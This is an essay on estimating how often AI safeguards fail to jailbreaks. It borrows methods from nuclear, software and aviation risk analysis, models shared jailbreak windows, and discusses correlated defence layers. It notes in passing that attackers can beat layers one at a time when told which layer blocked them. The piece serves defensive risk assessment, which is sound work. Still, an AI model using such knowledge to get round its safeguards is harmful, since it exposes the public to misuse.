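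Some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the study took three years and cost $3 million, and its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

The regulator then asked an outside group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. One weakness was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several systems. For example, the study had used an incorrect method to estimate the chance that an earthquake, which shakes the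 whole plant at once, would make safety systems fail together.

Lewis and colleagues also found the evidence for the method's accuracy weaker than it looked. WASH-1400 offered 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the prediction, but those predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component. A forecast of jailbreaks could have the same problem if its author checked it only on weak models, where failures are common.

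Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended WASH-1400 but agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

The commission disavowed WASH-1400's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred there. It was therefore much more useful for identifying the main sources of risk than for estimating the total risk. Lewis and colleagues had recommended roughly this use, and had advised against using absolute probabilities without adequate data.

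### Why testing alone falls short

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't predict its failures from records of worn parts. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

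Another approach is to test a program, fix each bug, and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

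Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. AI safeguards are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a developer can run a year's worth of harmful attempts in a few days.

But a fast test helps only if its results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long software tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test conditions and the method for deciding whether an answer is correct. Tests of safeguards raise the same doubts.

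### One full estimate

Suppose an AI assistant has 10,000 attackers a year, who make 50 attempts each, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds:

ordinary failures = N × k × p = 10,000 × 50 × 0.001 = 500 a year

These inputs are invented. In practice, N would probably be the hardest to estimate, because ban totals and reported campaigns are poor measures of how many attackers there are.

This estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers share. Let J be the number of shared jailbreaks a year, W the number of days each stays open, u the share of attempts that use one while it is open, and s its success rate. Then

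failures from shared jailbreaks = N × k × (J × W / 365) × u × s

With two jailbreaks a year, each open for 14 days, used in 10% of attempts and successful half the time, the result is

500,000 × (28 / 365) × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1,900

The total is therefore about 2,400 failures a year, and shared jailbreaks cause nearly four-fifths of them. If the developer closes each shared jailbreak within one day, these jailbreaks cause about 140 failures a year, and the total falls to about 640.

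The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten, starting from the 14-day window. It assumes that no two jailbreaks are open at once.

| Input | Starting value | Total failures if ten times lower | Total failures if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, N | 10,000 | 240 | 24,000 |
| Attempts per attacker, k | 50 | 240 | 24,000 |
| Ordinary bypass probability, p | 0.001 | 2,000 | 6,900 |
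| Shared jailbreaks a year, J | 2 | 690 | 19,700 |
| Days open, W | 14 | 690 | 19,700 |
| Share of attempts using one, u | 10% | 690 | 19,700 |
| Success rate of the jailbreak, s | 50% | 690 | 4,300 (at the maximum of 100%) |

N and k affect the number of failures most because they multiply everything else. The ordinary bypass probability p, which most safeguard tests measure, matters least. Making p ten times lower removes less than a fifth of the failures, while closing jailbreaks ten times faster removes 71%. But once each jailbreak stays open for only a day, most of the remaining failures are ordinary ones, and making p ten times lower removes about 71% of all those that remain.

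The inputs also differ in how well anyone knows them. Suppose the true N could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate and the true k three times higher or lower, with independent errors. If errors on a logarithmic scale follow a bell curve, their squares add up:

combined error factor = 10^√((log₁₀ 10)² + (log₁₀ 3)²) ≈ 13

Even if every input except k and N were known exactly, the total could be anywhere from about 190 to 31,000, which is a factor of about 13 either side of the central estimate. Learning k exactly would reduce that factor only to 10, but learning N to within a factor of three would reduce it to less than 5. A developer should therefore put most of its effort into the input it knows least about.

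Aviation has a problem much like the exposure window, because some failures go unnoticed when they happen and become dangerous only when combined with another. Where engineers can't eliminate such a failure, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure's rate multiplied by the time it stays hidden is no more than 1/1,000. The assistant's 28 open days a year are about 77 times that limit. To meet the limit with two jailbreaks a year, the developer would have to close each one within about four and a half hours, and the jailbreaks would still cause about 25 failures.

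### Working back from a target

A developer can also start from an acceptable number of failures and calculate the required p. Leaving shared jailbreaks aside, one expected failure in 500,000 attempts requires a p of 2 in a million. By the rule of three, supporting a p this low takes about 1.5 million representative trials without a failure.

A 95% chance of a failure-free year is a much stricter target. If λ is the expected number of failures a year, then e^(−λ) must be at least 0.95, so λ can be no more than about 0.051. With 500,000 attempts a year, p, the chance that any one attempt causes a failure, can be no more than about one in 10 million.

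| Target for ordinary failures | Largest acceptable p | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 expected a year | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 expected a year | 2 in a million | 1.5 million |
| 95% chance of none in a year | About 1 in 10 million | About 29 million |

Automated trials on this scale are affordable. At two cents each, 1.5 million trials would cost $30,000 and 29 million would cost $580,000. If each trial takes ten seconds and 100 run at once, the smaller test would take less than two days. But automated variations on known attacks show very little about what inventive people will try. Participants in Anthropic's bounties made roughly 100 attempts an hour, so 1.5 million human attempts would take about 15,000 hours and 29 million would take about 290,000 hours.

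An imperfect grader raises the requirement further. If it misses about a quarter of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, the test needs nearly 2 million trials instead of 1.5 million. If it also wrongly reports one success in 10,000 trials, people will have to read about 200 flagged trials to confirm that none was a real success.

Even with a perfect grader, a single genuine success would raise the number of trials needed from 1.5 million to about 2.4 million. The developer would presumably fix the flaw, but the fix would create a new system, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials should start again.

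A yearly target also becomes harder to meet as use grows. If the number of attackers doubles and the developer still wants one failure a year, p must halve and the test must double in size. Aviation's limit is a rate per flight hour, so it stays the same when people fly more.

Shared jailbreaks make both targets far harder to meet. They could be open for a total of only about 21 minutes a year without adding more than one expected failure. For a 95% chance of a failure-free year, the developer would have to prevent nearly all of them, because a single jailbreak open for one day would cause about 68 failures. If jailbreaks appear at random, this target allows no more than one every 20 years or so. By the rule of three, the developer would need almost 60 years without a jailbreak to show that they are this rare, and the system will change many times before then.

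### What a second layer adds

Developers try to reach low failure rates by combining safeguards. If two independent layers each miss 1% of attempts, both miss the same attempt one time in 10,000. For the assistant's 500,000 attempts a year, adding the second layer cuts expected failures from 5,000 to 50. In theory, six independent layers that each miss 10% would together miss one attempt in a million, or 0.5 expected failures a year, which meets the target of one.

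A method that defeats both layers removes this gain. If a and b are the two failure rates and r is the correlation between the layers' failures, then

chance that both fail = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

With two layers that each miss 1%, even a weak correlation accounts for most of the failures:

| Correlation | Chance that both layers fail | Failures in 500,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
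| 0 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 545 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2,525 |
| 1 | 1% | 5,000 |

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult, and separately trained classifiers can likewise fail on the same inputs.

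A small test can easily miss the dependence. Suppose two layers each miss one attempt in 1,000, and one attempt in 50,000 gets past both. In a test of 10,000 attempts, about ten will get past each layer, but there is an 82% chance that none will get past both. The tester might then assume independence, multiply the two rates, and report a p of one in a million. The true rate is 20 times higher, so the developer would expect one failure every two years and get ten a year.

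Butler and Finelli argue that unless a tester assumes two layers fail independently, showing that they rarely fail together takes as many trials as testing the whole system, because the tester has to measure how often both fail. The FAA's rule is therefore a sensible default for safeguards too. Until a developer has evidence that its layers fail independently, it should count a jailbreak that defeats them all as a single failure.

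Attackers who learn from their attempts can also defeat independent layers one at a time. If two layers each let through 1% of attempts, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt, and the attacker can keep what worked against one while trying to beat the other, about 200 may be enough. A developer can prevent some of this by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

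Some layers help without lowering p. Monitoring that discovers a jailbreak after attackers have started using it reduces W, and identity checks can reduce N and k. Wording that fools both the model and its classifier doesn't help an attacker create a new account, so these layers are more likely to fail for different reasons.

### Proposed thresholds and current commitments

Numerical limits on risk are common in other industries but rare in AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, and notes that AI companies don't seem to use them. The paper distinguishes between applying a threshold directly to a decision and using it indirectly, for example to decide how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards.

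Companies' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which require a company to add specified protections if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are only the source of the risk. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many attackers there are or how often the safeguards fail, so two companies could both comply even if one had a hundred times as many failures as the other.

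*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm the developer would accept. One of its thresholds refers to "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", a phrase that can't be put into the yearly formula.

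Companies also often promise to limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines, so the same model could pass under one framework and fail under another. If every company compares its model with those already on the market, each release can add a little risk and raise the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each added 10% would make the risk about 2.6 times as high.

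The law doesn't specify a method either. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. They think experts don't yet agree on what the state of the art is.

To see what a numerical threshold would require, we can borrow one. In British nuclear regulation, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Let g be the chance that a single safeguard failure leads to a fatal attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. When the result is small,

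yearly chance of a fatal attack ≈ expected failures per year × g

With 2,400 failures a year, the assistant stays below the upper limit only if g is less than one in 24 million. With one failure a year, g can be as high as one in 10,000. So we can turn a risk threshold into a limit on failures only after estimating g, which will differ enormously between a request for a phishing email and one for a nerve agent. This is another reason to weight failures by severity before comparing them with a target.

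### Whether the inputs are good enough

The main argument for numerical targets is that people can check them. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage doesn't rise, everyone can see the prediction was wrong. A company that promises "significantly" reduced risk can hardly be wrong. Numbers also help people who disagree about the total find which input they disagree about.

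Critics reply that a precise target can produce false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners think it is infeasible to establish probabilities for design faults, and that demanding them invites self-delusion. Past risk analyses give this view some support. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". WASH-1400 had far better data than any estimate of AI misuse, yet its critics and defenders agreed that it had understated its uncertainty.

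These methods may also work less well for AI than for reactors. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, but can't do this with a neural network. They recommend estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Broad bands suit the assistant because an estimate of 2,400 failures with an error factor of 13 is too uncertain for more than one significant figure.

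British safety regulation takes another approach, requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this principle for harms so severe that multiplying probability by damage stops being useful. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, so a good safeguard scores no better than a bad one. Under the British principle, the developer must keep adding protections until the next one would cost far more than it was worth. This requires less knowledge of attackers. For example, closing jailbreaks in one day instead of 14 removes about 74% of the assistant's failures whether there are 1,000 attackers or 100,000, because the number of attackers cancels out of the comparison.

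But applying the principle still requires some estimate of the total. If the remaining 26% means six failures a year, a developer might reasonably stop there, but if it means 60,000, the developer probably shouldn't offer the model. Even a very uncertain estimate can show whether the assistant meets a target that is far enough outside the estimated range. If the developer wants no more than one failure a year, an estimate of 190 to 31,000 is enough to show that the assistant misses the target by a wide margin. If the developer would accept 2,000, it can't tell from the same range whether the assistant meets the target.

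It makes sense to set firm numerical targets for quantities that developers can measure and control, such as the time it takes to close a jailbreak or the success rate in a specified test. A target for the yearly total should state how confident the developer must be of meeting it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one benefit of using probabilities is that they sometimes show how little confidence anyone can have in a system before it is in use.

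Littlewood and Strigini see three options when the evidence can't support a target: the developer can keep the system out of use, release it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict target at first. A small release can make the evidence easier to obtain without relaxing the yearly target. If the assistant initially went to so few people that it had only 100 attackers, one expected failure a year would require a p of one in 5,000, which 15,000 clean trials would be enough to support.
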